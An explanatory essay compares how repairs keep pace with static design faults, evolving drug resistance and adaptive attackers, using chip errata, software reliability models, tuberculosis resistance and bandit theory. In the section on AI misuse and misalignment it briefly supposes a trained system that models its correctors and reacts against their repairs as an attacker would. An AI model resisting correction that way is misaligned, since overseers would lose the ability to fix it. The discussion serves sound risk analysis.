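# Correcting faults against attackers, against evolution and in fixed designs, and which of these AI risk resembles

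## What a correction race is, and three kinds of it

People who build or maintain complicated systems seldom find every fault before the system goes into use, so they repair the rest while more faults appear or are discovered. A correction race is the contest between the rate at which harmful faults appear or are found and the rate at which people repair them. Chip makers, hospitals and software companies all run such races. Whether repairs can keep up depends a good deal on what causes the failures, and the causes can be very different.

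In 1994 Professor Nicely, a number theorist, noticed that three computers with Intel's Pentium processor gave the wrong answer for 1/824633702441, while his older machines gave the right one. Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, traces the mistake to missing entries in a lookup table inside the chip's division circuit. Every chip of that design had the same entries missing. This is a static fault, a design mistake that neither changes nor adapts when people look for it or repair it.

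An infection can change by blind evolution, meaning random variation and selection with no foresight and no model of the defender. Chen, Huang and Shie (2020), in *Evolution of Multi-Resistance to Vancomycin, Daptomycin, and Linezolid in Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus aureus*, sequenced 32 successive samples of bacteria from one patient's blood, over 1,356 days in which several courses of treatment failed. The samples showed growing resistance to the three antibiotics in the title. Mutations arise whether or not they are useful. The drug supplies the selection pressure (conditions under which some variants survive more often than others) by killing the susceptible cells and leaving the rest to multiply.

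The last case comes from satellite television. Broadcasters encrypted their signals and gave each subscriber a smartcard to unlock them. When a customer stopped paying, the broadcaster sent the decoder an over-the-air command to disable the card. *Programming Satan's Computer*, by Anderson and Needham, describes how pirates replaced a chip in the decoder with one that blocked this command. Later, possibly by probing a single card, attackers obtained a cryptographic key that could reactivate disabled cards. Attacks of this sort cost the industry hundreds of millions of pounds. The pirates were adaptive attackers, a term for any person, group or program that observes a defence and changes its plan in response.

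The cases differ in whether the source of failure searches for weak points, whether it reacts to repair, and whether it chooses when and where to strike.

| Source of failure | Searches? | Reacts to repair? | Chooses when and where to strike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static fault (the Pentium's table) | No | No | No |
| Blind evolution (the infection) | Only through random variation | Yes, through selection | No |
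| Adaptive attacker (the pirates) | Yes | Yes, by changing plan | Yes |

These labels describe whatever drives the failures, which may not be the flaw itself. The flaw in the pay-TV system, an unencrypted disabling message, did not change by itself any more than the flaw in the Pentium's table did. But people were looking for it, and they looked again after each repair. A flaw can be part of a race against chance for years, then become part of a race against attackers once somebody takes an interest in it.

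### Murphy's computer and Satan's

Anderson and Needham gave the contrast between chance and malice its best-known form. They observe that most engineers assume a computer that works more or less well and a program that is probably fairly bad. They call this Murphy's computer, after the law that whatever can go wrong will. A network under an opponent's control is Satan's computer, and its answers may be "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". In his 2001 foreword to Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, Schneier writes that a reliable program has to work despite random errors, while a secure one has to work even when an intelligent adversary repeatedly tries to make it fail in the worst way at the worst time.

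Their evidence is the record of cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages (typically two to five) that computers use to identify each other and agree on keys. Even programs this short have contained errors that went unnoticed for years. In a protocol that Denning and Sacco published in 1982, Alice signs a fresh key and a timestamp, encrypts the package so that only Bob can open it, and sends it to him. The signed part does not name Bob, so he can open the package, re-encrypt its signed contents for Charlie, and impersonate Alice until the timestamp expires. Abadi noticed this in 1994, twelve years after publication. A flaw in a protocol that Needham himself had published with Schroeder went unnoticed for seventeen years. Tests against random faults would almost certainly have missed the Denning-Sacco error, because random noise does not decrypt a signed message and re-encrypt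 it for a third person.

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, use a smaller example. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line and adds a checksum, a short number computed from the message. Bob recomputes the checksum from what he receives and compares the two. Suppose, for simplicity, that the checksum is the last digit of the sum of the message's digits. Alice sends 4072, whose digits add up to 13, so the checksum is 3. If noise turns the 7 into a 1, Bob's digits add up to 7, which doesn't match the checksum, so he knows that something went wrong. But if Eve intercepts the message and changes it to 9072, whose digits add up to 18, she can also change the checksum to 8, and Bob's check passes.

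A 32-bit checksum fails to detect random garbling only about once in 4.3 billion times, but Eve can get past it every time, because anyone can compute the checksum for an altered message. The same is true of a better checksum. A message authentication code stops her because it depends on a secret key as well as on the message, so she cannot compute the right code for a message she has altered.

Defences against chance faults tend to fail against attackers, and the reverse is also true. McDermott, Kim and Froscher (2003), in *Merging Paradigms of Survivability and Security*, call chance faults "gremlins" and skilled, well-supplied attackers "hard intruders". Engineers protect systems from gremlins with redundancy. If each of three copies has one chance in a thousand of failing in a given month, and the failures are independent, all three fail together about once in a billion months. But a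 hard intruder who has worked out how to break one copy can repeat the attack on the other two, so the failures are no longer independent. Security engineers rely on a few trusted components that no intruder can reach, but a gremlin can occur in any component, including a trusted one, at any point in its life, and logical verification cannot prevent it.

Lin and colleagues use this contrast to define AI safety as a system's property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes, and AI security as its property of withstanding intentional attacks. Usage varies (they note that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 counts malicious use under safety), but the division by intent is clear enough to work with. However, intent concerns only how a harm starts, while the course of a correction race depends on what happens after a repair. The resistant infection involved no malice, but unlike a garbled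 message, it changed in response to the attempt to correct it.

### How many faults remain

A simple model shows what keeping up means. Suppose that new faults appear at a steady rate *b*, and that repairers remove a constant share *c* of the outstanding ones in each unit of time. If *N* is the number outstanding, then

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = b - cN$$

The stock stops changing when monthly repairs, *cN*, equal monthly arrivals, *b*, which happens at *N* = *b*/*c*. With 100 new faults a month and 10% of the stock repaired monthly, it settles at 1,000. A system that starts with no faults has about 700 outstanding after one year and 910 after two.

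So a team that keeps up still has 1,000 unrepaired faults at any time, each of which lasts ten months on average. Doubling the repair rate or halving the rate at which faults appear would cut that number to 500. The model also assumes that the team's output grows with the backlog, which is optimistic. If the team could make at most 80 repairs a month while 100 faults still appeared, the backlog would grow by 20 every month without limit.

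When faults are static, nothing reacts to repair, so the two rates stay the same. In a design that nobody alters any more, *b* is zero and the stock of faults shrinks. At a repair rate of 10% a month, 1,000 faults fall to about 300 in a year and 90 in two, provided the repairs introduce no new faults.

Under blind evolution, treatment favours the variants that resist it, so *c* falls as people use the treatment. If *c* drops from 10% to 2%, the settling level rises from 1,000 to 5,000, even though faults appear no faster and the repairers work as hard as before. The repairers then need a new treatment, and variants that resist that one will start to spread too.

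Attackers may change the outcome without changing either rate, because the number of remaining faults stops being a good measure of harm. If faults cause accidents by chance, and each is equally likely to, fixing 900 out of 1,000 prevents about 90% of the accidents. But an attacker needs only one fault and will look for it among the remaining 100. The protection gained from the 900 repairs then depends on how much harder the remaining faults are to find and use, which the model does not include.

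### What a defender can guarantee

Mathematicians study a formal version of these situations in the theory of online decisions. In each round, a learner picks one of several options and suffers a loss. For a defender, the options might be different defences. The theory distinguishes cases by how the losses are set. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) starts with the mildest case, in which each option's loss is drawn at random from a distribution that never changes. In harder cases an adversary sets the losses. An oblivious adversary can choose any losses as long as they don't depend on what the learner does, while an adaptive adversary can base them on the learner's choices.

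*Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (Chen, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which random choices protect a computer only if its adversary can't see them. The computer has two pages of memory and a fast cache with room for one. Each round, the adversary requests a page. If the page isn't in the cache, that is a miss, and the computer picks at random which page to hold next. An adaptive adversary sees the pick and requests the other page, so it forces a miss in every round. An oblivious adversary has to choose all its requests in advance, so its chance of getting *n* misses in *n* rounds is 1/2<sup>*n*</sup>, or less than one in a thousand for ten rounds.

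The usual measure of a learner's success is regret, its total loss minus the loss of the best single option played throughout. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that this measure is misleading when the opponent reacts, because it is calculated as if the opponent would have made the same moves against a different player. They propose policy regret, which compares the learner's loss with the loss the best option would have led to, including the effect of the opponent's reactions. They prove that no learner can guarantee low policy regret against every adaptive adversary with unbounded memory. For any learner, some adversary makes policy regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so the average per round never shrinks towards zero.

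The proof relies on the fact that any learner has some option that it picks first with a probability *p* greater than zero. The adversary assigns no loss in round one. From round two on, it assigns a loss of 1 every round if the learner's first move was that option and 0 otherwise, whatever the learner does later. Over *T* rounds the learner expects to lose about *pT*, while playing any other option from the start would have lost nothing. If the learner chooses its first move evenly among ten options, it expects to lose about 100 over 1,000 rounds and 1,000 over 10,000. Ordinary regret stays at zero because all options have the same loss within each round.

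This adversary is simple, since it only remembers one move and punishes it forever. The theorem proves only that such an opponent exists for each learner, not that real attackers behave this way. It is more useful for showing that the difficulty lies in early choices with permanent consequences. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (Ryabko and Hutter, 2008) had already reached a similar conclusion by studying when learning succeeds. It proved that learning can succeed in a broad class of reactive environments if no mistake is a trap and recovery is fast enough that the lasting loss from a run of mistakes grows more slowly than the run itself.

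The learner can also do well if the opponent's memory is limited. For an adversary that reacts only to the last *m* rounds, Arora and colleagues have the learner repeat each choice for a block of more than *m* rounds and judge it by its average result over the block. This gives reactions to earlier choices time to die away. If the number of options is finite, policy regret then grows only as *T*<sup>2/3</sup>, where *T* is the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, the average regret per round falls tenfold when the number of rounds increases a thousandfold.

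When both sides' moves change the situation they face next, an opponent's bounded memory is not enough to make efficient learning possible. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) obtains efficient learning only when the opponent also sticks to one rule of response and answers similar strategies in similar ways. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends efficient learning to opponents whose memory fades steadily but never ends, and to learners who see only part of the situation. It still requires the opponent's responses to vary smoothly with the learner's strategy.

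Real attackers probably satisfy these conditions only in part. In one of the pay-TV systems that Anderson and Needham describe, somebody with a valid card posted a log to the internet that let other people decrypt recorded programmes, and attackers do not lose that kind of memory on a convenient schedule. The infection is harder to classify. It is adaptive in the formal sense, because the losses depend on past treatment, but that sense does not require anybody to be plotting. Slivkins gives equally innocent examples, such as readers who slowly get used to a website's new layout.

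### Misuse, misalignment and release in steps

AI misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system for purposes its developer forbids. Lin and colleagues also apply the word to users who rely in good faith on a chatbot's wrong medical advice. The narrower sense suits correction races better because only deliberate misusers have a reason to look for a way around the repair. AI misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues or does something its developers and users did not intend, without a person directing it to.

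Developers who practise iterative deployment deliberately enter a correction race, releasing AI systems in steps and correcting each one using what they learn from its use. This makes sense if early mistakes are recoverable and the lessons of one release still hold for the next. Those conditions are close to the ones under which the learner has the advantage in the theorems above.

Misuse seems to belong with the pirates, but it is much less clear where misalignment belongs. Lin and colleagues list misaligned objectives alongside software bugs, as a safety problem with no malice behind it, which would put misalignment with the Pentium. But training keeps some behaviours and discards others, which somewhat resembles a drug acting on bacteria, and a system that could model the people correcting it might react to them as an attacker does. It is therefore an open question which race misuse and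 misalignment each resemble, and under what conditions correction keeps up.

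## Design faults that do not change: software bugs and chip errata

Static faults are the easiest kind to correct because nothing adapts to defeat the repairs. If the design is otherwise left unchanged, each successful repair leaves one fewer fault. If all faults were equally easy to find, the number remaining would fall by a constant percentage each month.

Large programs improve much more slowly than that. Anderson explains this informally in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*. After ten minutes of testing, a tester might find a fault with a mean time between failures (MTBF, the average running time before it causes a failure) of ten minutes. After half an hour, with some luck, they might find one with an MTBF of 42 minutes. After a million hours, testers have found most faults with an MTBF below a million hours, and the rest take even longer to appear.

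### Why ten times the reliability takes ten times the testing

The chance that any single fault survives falls exponentially with testing, but the failure rate of a large program falls only as *K*/*t*, where *t* is the number of tests and *K* is a constant. *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (Brady, Anderson and Ball, 1999) uses a model to show how many exponential declines can add up to this slower one.

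Suppose that fault *i* makes a share *E<sub>i</sub>* of randomly chosen tests fail, and that testers repair each fault as soon as it causes a failure. The fault survives one test with probability 1 − *E<sub>i</sub>* and *t* tests with probability (1 − *E<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>*t*</sup>, which is very close to *e*<sup>−*E<sub>i</sub>t*</sup> when *E<sub>i</sub>* is small. A fault that makes one test in 100 fail has a 37% chance of surviving 100 tests, but less than one chance in 20,000 of surviving 1,000.

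A fault can cause failures later only if it has survived, so its expected contribution to the failure rate is *E<sub>i</sub>* times its chance of survival. Adding up all the faults gives the expected failure rate of the program after *t* tests:

$$E(t)=\sum_i E_i\,e^{-E_i t}$$

There is a limit on how large this can be. Each failure leads to the removal of one fault, so the number of faults removed so far equals the average failure rate so far multiplied by *t*. Since the failure rate only ever falls, the present rate can't exceed that average. If the program started with *N*<sub>0</sub> faults and *N*(*t*) remain, then

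$$E(t)\le\frac{N_0-N(t)}{t}$$

For example, if testers expect to find 50 faults in 10,000 hours, the expected failure rate at the end is at most one per 200 hours. Brady and colleagues derive the limit using an analogue of thermodynamic entropy, but it holds whenever the failure rate never rises.

Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, derive a similar limit by asking which missed fault would be the worst. Testers have probably already found a fault that fails often, and a fault that hardly ever fails does little harm. The worst fault lies in between, with a failure rate of 1/*t*. It adds 1/(*et*), or about 0.37/*t*, to the program's expected failure rate, so a program that started with *N* faults has an expected failure rate of at most *N*/(*et*).

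These limits allow the failure rate to fall faster than 1/*t*, and it would do so if all the faults had similar rates. It falls as 1/*t* when the rates are spread evenly over many orders of magnitude, with as many faults that fail once in 100 to 1,000 hours as once in 1,000 to 10,000 hours, and so on. The density of faults with rate *E* is then *K*/*E*, and the sum becomes

$$\int_0^\infty E\cdot\frac{K}{E}\,e^{-Et}\,dE=\frac{K}{t}$$

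To see this in numbers, take a program with 600 faults. A hundred of them have an MTBF of 10 hours each, another hundred have an MTBF of 100 hours, and so on up to a million hours. The formula gives these averages:

| Hours of testing | Faults left | MTBF of the whole program |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 426 | 2.1 hours |
| 1,000 | 326 | 21 hours |
| 10,000 | 226 | 213 hours |
| 100,000 | 127 | 2,180 hours |

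Each row takes ten times as much testing as the one above it, makes the program about ten times as reliable, and removes about 100 more faults. Removing that many faults takes 900 more hours of testing after the first 100 hours, but 90,000 more after the first 10,000. Even then, a fifth of the original faults remain.

Demonstrating very high reliability by testing therefore takes an extremely long time. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that for a 90% chance of running for a year without failure, a program that starts with ten faults may need up to 37 years of prior operation and correction. To guarantee at most one failure in a billion hours, it may need up to 42,000 years for each initial fault. Running copies on a thousand machines at once would still take up to 42 years per fault.

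The upper limits follow from the model's assumptions, but the even spread of failure rates is an empirical claim about real programs. Brady and colleagues infer it partly from how hard large systems are to debug and partly from data on IBM's software. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield assume a different spread, suggested by earlier research, and get a less pessimistic limit. Direct tests of such models seem scarce. In *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, Jones (2025) says he has read many papers on software reliability models based on running time and found none that compared the predicted time to the next fault with the actual time. So *K*/*t* is more useful for explaining why reliability grows slowly than for predicting when a particular program will next fail.

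### When the assumptions fail

The law describes an average over many faults, so it is little use for predicting how a program with only one will behave. Suppose the fault causes a failure every 1,000 hours on average. After 1,000 hours of testing, there is a 37% chance that the fault is still there, causing failures at the same rate, and a 63% chance that the program is perfect, so the average failure rate matches neither outcome. A system with only a few faults also tends to improve faster than one with many, because the exponential decline of its worst fault dominates.

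Another assumption is that testers choose tests at random from the inputs that users will supply, but in practice they concentrate on what they know. If a team spends all its tests on one tenth of a program, that tenth becomes as reliable as if the team had run ten times as many tests on the whole, while the other nine tenths don't improve. The team's measurements make the program look very reliable until somebody else tries it. Brady and colleagues report from experience that a second tester often finds important bugs quite quickly. They also prove a version of Murphy's law, that testing removes the smallest number of faults consistent with the tests applied. Faults outside the tested uses remain when customers start using the program differently.

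Adding up hours across many machines can mislead too. Techzine's *Chip errata* page describes a timer bug that makes AMD's EPYC Rome processors crash after 1,044 days without a reboot. Testing a thousand machines for 100 days each would total 100,000 machine-days, but no machine would run long enough to reveal the bug.

In the model, testers also repair each fault at its first failure. According to Anderson, IBM used to fix bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. In Bishop and Bloomfield's version of the model, waiting for *d* failures before each repair has the same effect as dividing the testing time by *d*. If each repair waited for eight reports, a program would need eight times as much running time to reach the same guaranteed reliability.

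Repairs can also introduce new faults. *Zero Defect Software* puts the share of fixes that lead to deeper failures at 15% or more when programmers write code informally and then test and fix it unit by unit. Brady and colleagues discuss a version of their model in which each failure reduces the number of remaining faults by only 0.85, and the analysis is similar. They expect the simpler version to remain a good approximation where developers can rerun automated tests after every change, since those tests catch new faults in the parts already tested.

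### IBM's five-thousand-year faults

Much of the evidence comes from a study that Ed Adams published in the *IBM Journal of Research and Development* in 1984. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control*, report that Adams examined every failure report for nine of IBM's most widely used software products over several years. The data group faults by how long a user would have to run the product, on average, before meeting each one. Cobb and Mills give these averages for the nine products:

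| Years of use before a failure | Share of faults | Share of failures a typical user meets |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

About a third of the faults (31.2% to 34.3%, depending on the product) would affect a given user only once in 5,000 years. The 1.4% of faults that occurred most often caused 53.7% of the failures.

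These figures only partly fit the even spread behind the *K*/*t* law. Each row covers roughly a threefold range of failure rates, so an even spread would put the same share of faults in every row, but the share roughly doubles from row to row among the more common faults and starts to level off only among the rarest. Brady and colleagues see the same change in the data and find good agreement with their model at low failure rates.

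The manufacturer can still learn of a 5,000-year fault. If 5,000 customers run the product all the time, one of them will hit the fault about once a year, and the manufacturer will write a repair that almost nobody else needs. Should the other customers install it anyway? Adams used the term "preventive service" for installing fixes before the faults cause users trouble.

The risk of a bad repair can easily outweigh the benefit. Removing a 5,000-year fault prevents 0.0002 failures a year for a customer. If 15% of fixes add a new fault, and each added fault causes a failure every 50 years, installing the fix adds an expected 0.003 failures a year, fifteen times as many as it prevents. A fix for a 1.58-year fault, with the same risk of a bad repair, prevents about 0.63 failures a year and is clearly worth installing.

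Adams concluded that most of the benefit of preventive service comes from removing relatively few high-rate faults, which users find early in a product's life. Once the code has had some hundreds of months of use, a typical user does better to fix most of the remaining faults only after they cause trouble. This advice assumes that users encounter faults by chance, so it would not hold against an attacker who searches for them.

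Cobb and Mills also say Adams found that most failures came from an attempt to fix an earlier one. In the abstract of the 1984 paper, Adams claims only that fixes can introduce errors that cause additional problems.

Few later datasets can settle such questions. Jones (2020) points out in *What do we know about software reliability?* that most fault data do not record how much people used the software. Adams had usage data because IBM charged its customers by machine usage.

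Without usage data, a count of faults can be misleading. *Software metrics* (Fenton and Neil, 1999) describes a study of two releases of a major commercial system divided into hundreds of modules. Almost all the faults that testers found before release were in modules that then showed almost no faults in operation. Fenton and Neil suggest that the modules with many known faults may have been tested more thoroughly. If so, a long list of repaired faults may be a good sign.

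### Errata in chips

Chip makers face the same problem, but their repairs cost more. To change a circuit after manufacture, they have to produce a new version of the chip, called a respin. *Performance Verification of the AmpereOne CPU Core* (2026) calls verification the largest single investment in designing a new microprocessor. Even a bug that doesn't require a respin often needs an expensive workaround that limits the chip's performance.

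Engineers catch most design bugs before a chip goes on sale. Intel's Pentium 4 had about 8,000 bugs designed into it, according to lecture slides from MIT's *Fuzzing*. Sarangi writes that manufacturers find tens or even hundreds of design errors in almost every modern processor after shipment. If 100 of the Pentium 4's bugs reached customers, engineers caught nearly 99% beforehand.

An erratum is a known error in a chip that the maker has already sold. Solt, Jattke and Razavi (2022) built *RemembERR*, a database of every publicly available erratum for Intel Core and AMD processors from 2008 to 2022. They collected 2,563 entries from the makers' documents and merged duplicates by comparing titles and inspecting entries manually. Merging reduced Intel's 2,057 entries to 743 distinct errata and AMD's 506 to 385, for a total of 1,128. Raw counts can therefore greatly overstate the number of separate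 errors, as with the more than 2,600 Intel and AMD errata cited in *ISAAC* (2025), a paper on processor testing.

Two researchers independently labelled each erratum by its triggers, the operating mode in which it occurs and what a user would observe, then resolved their disagreements over seven rounds. They found that 49% of errata need at least two different types of trigger at once, which helps to explain why testing misses them. If a random test has a one in a thousand chance of including each of two independent triggers, it has a one in a million chance of including both. The most common triggers involved changes to configuration settings and power management.

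Some errata lasted through 11 generations of processors. A static fault can last this long because designers reuse parts of old designs. *ReFuzz* (2025) gives an example in three open-source processors, Rocket Core, BOOMV3 and BOOMV4. All three wrongly increase a counter of completed instructions when they execute two particular instructions, because they contain the same faulty module. Correcting the shared module could fix future versions of all three, but only if somebody notices the fault and applies the correction to each design.

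*RemembERR* also reports that Intel and AMD suggested no workaround for 35.9% and 28.1% of their errata, respectively. These figures do not measure how many errata were never repaired, since a maker may correct an erratum in a later chip without offering a workaround for the old one, and a workaround may leave the mistake in the silicon. The public record for older chips can also shrink, because Intel reserves the right to drop errata from its published lists once it stops making that version of a chip, as Luu notes in *We saw some really bad Intel CPU bugs in 2015*.

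Recent work has looked for ways to find more errors before manufacture. *ISAAC* notes that engineers can fairly easily write a test that triggers a known bug and check later designs for it. Unknown bugs that appear only after very rare combinations or long sequences of operations are much harder to find, because exposing them takes more testing than the schedule allows. *ISAAC* therefore proposes learning from past bugs and running far more tests in parallel on programmable hardware. Under the *K*/*t* law, however, testing ten times faster improves reliability at most about tenfold.

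Mathematical proof can avoid the law because it can cover every case instead of sampling. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (2025) describes a proof effort on an existing processor core with newly added memory protections. The work revealed around 30 bugs, almost all in the additions and some exploitable. The design was still fairly immature, so ordinary testing would have caught some of these too. The count excludes related bugs that designers introduced while trying to fix earlier ones.

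### Replacement, updates and damage

The Pentium division error of 1994 was a single mistake, but it was expensive to correct. It came from missing entries in a table built into the circuit, which nobody could change after sale, so Intel had to replace chips. Sarangi puts the cost of the recall at $475 million.

Chip makers can now correct some errors by updating a processor's microcode, the low-level instructions that control how it works. In *XSAVES Instruction May Fail to Save XMM Registers*, Ormandy describes an error in AMD's Zen 2 family of processors that could discard changes to the numbers a program was working on. AMD released a microcode update on 9 August 2022, and after installing it, Ormandy could no longer reproduce the error.

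Svelto, who sorts through crash reports from users of the Firefox browser, explains that makers can rarely use microcode updates to fix bugs in circuits on a critical path (the slowest chain of operations, which limits the chip's speed). Some microcode fixes work only if the processor loads them as it starts up. An operating system update may then come too late, and the owner needs new firmware for the machine.

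Svelto also mentions Intel's first-generation Raptor Lake processors, which suffered failures that seemed random. In 2024 Intel traced the instability in its 13th and 14th generation desktop chips to faulty microcode that requested excessive voltage, which damaged chips over time. A microcode update could prevent further damage of this kind, but it couldn't repair chips that were already unstable, so their owners needed replacements.

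This fault did not change, but the harm from it accumulated. If, for illustration, the excess voltage ruined 1% of working chips each month, an update that arrived after a year would be too late for about 11% of them. Correcting the microcode does not repair damaged hardware, which needs a separate remedy. Physical weaknesses in chips are also hard to find in advance. Computer Architecture Today points out that they may show up only at particular combinations of voltage, temperature and workload, so testing alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

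### What correction needs in order to keep up

The number of static faults falls reliably only if the design stays fixed, and software designs usually change. *A model of large program development* states a "law of continuing change", by which a system in use keeps changing until it becomes cheaper to freeze and rebuild it. New code brings new faults, including common ones like those that testers removed from the old code long ago.

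After 100,000 hours of testing, the program with 600 initial faults has an MTBF of 2,180 hours. If its developers then add a component with 60 faults, spread over failure rates in the same way, and test it for 1,000 hours, the new component fails about once in 213 hours. This lowers the MTBF of the whole program to about 194 hours. Adding a tenth as many faults as the program started with has cancelled the whole gain from the last 90,000 hours of testing. Replacing the whole design, as a developer does when replacing an old AI model with a newly trained one, could set the process back further.

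People also have to notice the failures and survive them, since every repair under this method requires at least one failure. In the same example, each tenfold gain in reliability takes about 100 failures. That may be tolerable for a word processor, but not if each failure could crash an aircraft. A failure that nobody notices doesn't lead to a repair. The Pentium didn't stop or display a warning when it divided wrongly, and Nicely could recognise the error because older machines gave a different answer.

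The repair then has to reach the copies in use before they suffer damage that it can't reverse. Software may need only one corrected file, but fixing the Pentium required a new chip for each affected customer who wanted one.

Repairs must also add fewer faults than they remove. If each repair introduces *r* new faults on average, and *r* is less than one, clearing *N* faults takes *N*/(1 − *r*) repairs. Clearing 1,000 faults takes about 1,180 repairs when *r* is 15% and 2,000 when it is 50%. At 100%, the number of faults does not fall. Even when the number falls on average, the product can become less reliable, because the new faults may cause failures more often than the old ones did. This happened in the preventive service example, where each fix removed one 5,000-year fault but had a 15% chance of adding a 50-year fault.

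## Resistance that evolves without foresight

Repairing a static fault leaves the other faults as they were, but treating an infection changes the population of bacteria that remains. The few bacteria that survive the drug pass on their resistance, and their descendants take over the food and space the dead cells had used.

Resistance can evolve quickly. Kennedy and Read (2017), in *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?*, report that six years after penicillin came into use, most samples of *Staphylococcus aureus* from British hospitals were resistant to it. Resistance to the great majority of antimicrobial drugs has developed similarly.

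### Resistant cells appear before the drug does

For a long time biologists did not know whether exposure to a threat makes some bacteria resistant or only reveals the ones that already were. Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück answered the question in 1943 for *E. coli* and a virus that kills it. *Isolating Escherichia coli strains for recombinant protein production* describes how they spread samples of bacteria on plates containing the virus, where only resistant cells could form colonies. Some samples came from a single culture and others from many cultures that had grown separately.

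If contact with the virus caused the resistance, every cell would have the same small chance of becoming resistant on the plate, whichever culture it came from. But if mutations arise during growth, the number of resistant cells depends on when they occur. A mutation in the last division before plating leaves one resistant cell, while a mutation ten divisions earlier leaves about a thousand (2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024). Most cultures should then contain few resistant cells and an occasional one should contain a great many, while samples from the same culture should contain similar numbers. Luria and Delbrück found this pattern, so the resistant cells must have arisen before they were exposed to the virus.

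Greenspan and Kukan (2024) add in *Historical Highlight* that a different bacterial strain might have given results that were harder to interpret, since biologists have recently discovered other mechanisms by which bacteria resist viruses. The conclusion has held up well for resistance by mutation. It implies that a drug-resistant variant may already be present when a patient takes the first pill.

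### The arithmetic of one drug and of two

A population that grows from one cell to *N* cells goes through about *N* divisions. If a fraction *m* of divisions produces a resistant cell, about *Nm* resistance mutations occur during this growth, so roughly *Nm* or more resistant cells are present when treatment starts. With two drugs and independent mutation rates *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub>, a single division produces resistance to both with probability *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub>, so the expected number of these double mutations is *Nm*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub>.

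Tuberculosis shows what this means in practice. The two main drugs against it are isoniazid and rifampicin. *Comparative fitness analysis of D-cycloserine resistant mutants* gives the rates of mutation to resistance as 4.8 × 10<sup>−8</sup> per division for isoniazid and 3.2 × 10<sup>−9</sup> for rifampicin. A patient usually has no clear symptoms until the lungs contain between 10<sup>8</sup> and 10<sup>10</sup> bacteria, according to Colijn, Cohen and colleagues (2011), in *Spontaneous Emergence of Multiple Drug Resistance in Tuberculosis before and during Therapy*. Multiplying gives the following expected numbers of mutations:

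| Bacteria at the start of treatment | Resistant to isoniazid | Resistant to rifampicin | Resistant to both, from one division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>8</sup> | 4.8 | 0.32 | 1.5 × 10<sup>−8</sup> |
| 10<sup>9</sup> | 48 | 3.2 | 1.5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| 10<sup>10</sup> | 480 | 32 | 1.5 × 10<sup>−6</sup> |

A doctor who prescribes isoniazid alone will almost always leave some resistant bacteria alive. Doctors learned this from streptomycin, the first antibiotic that worked against tuberculosis. In a British trial published in 1948, patients who took it improved impressively at first, but it did not cure them. *Medical management of genitourinary tuberculosis* reports that 75% of them developed resistant strains within three months. The table suggests that if doctors use two drugs at once, fewer than two patients in a million would start treatment with a bacterium resistant to both.

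That figure is too low, because the two mutations can happen in different divisions. A bacterium can become resistant to isoniazid early in the infection and multiply for weeks, and any of its descendants can then become resistant to rifampicin.

There are also more than *Nm* of these descendants. About half of all the divisions happen in the population's last doubling, when each mutation leaves one resistant cell. The doubling before that had half as many divisions, but each of its mutations has left two resistant cells by the end. Each doubling therefore contributes about the same number of resistant cells, and a population of 10<sup>10</sup> has doubled about 33 times, so the average number of resistant cells is more than ten times *Nm*. Colijn and colleagues estimate an average of about 5,000 for isoniazid, compared with hundreds in earlier estimates, and some patients have many times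 the average.

Producing 5,000 isoniazid-resistant cells takes about 5,000 divisions, and a mutation to rifampicin resistance could occur in each one. At the rate of 3.3 × 10<sup>−9</sup> that Colijn and colleagues use, the chance of at least one such mutation is about 1 in 60,000. Their full model also allows for bacteria killed by the immune system, which means the population needed more divisions to reach the same size. It gives a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 that double resistance appears before treatment, compared with earlier estimates of around 1 in 10 million. The new estimate comes from a model, and Colijn and colleagues note that nobody had measured the rate directly.

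Even so, this kind of bad luck explains very little of the resistance doctors see. The World Health Organization estimated that there were about 440,000 new cases of tuberculosis resistant to both drugs in 2008. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, 4.4 billion patients would be needed to produce that many cases by chance before treatment. Nearly all of these cases must have arisen in other ways, chiefly through lapses in treatment and people catching strains that were already resistant.

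### Climbing one step at a time

High resistance usually takes several mutations, and populations tend to acquire them one after another. *Spatiotemporal microbial evolution on antibiotic landscapes* (Baym, Lieberman and colleagues, 2016) showed this happening on a plate of agar 120 cm long and 60 cm wide. The outer regions contained no antibiotic. The next regions in contained 3 times the dose of trimethoprim that stops ordinary *E. coli*, and the dose rose tenfold with each further region, up to 3,000 times. On a plate with ciprofloxacin, the equivalent range was 20 to 20,000 times.

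The bacteria spread from the drug-free ends until they reached a dose in which they could not grow. When a resistant mutant appeared at that boundary, its descendants spread across the next region until they stopped at the next boundary, and the process repeated. The bacteria overran the strongest trimethoprim dose in 10 days and the strongest ciprofloxacin dose in 12. Samples taken at the end could withstand about 10,000 times as much trimethoprim, or 100,000 times as much ciprofloxacin, as their ancestors.

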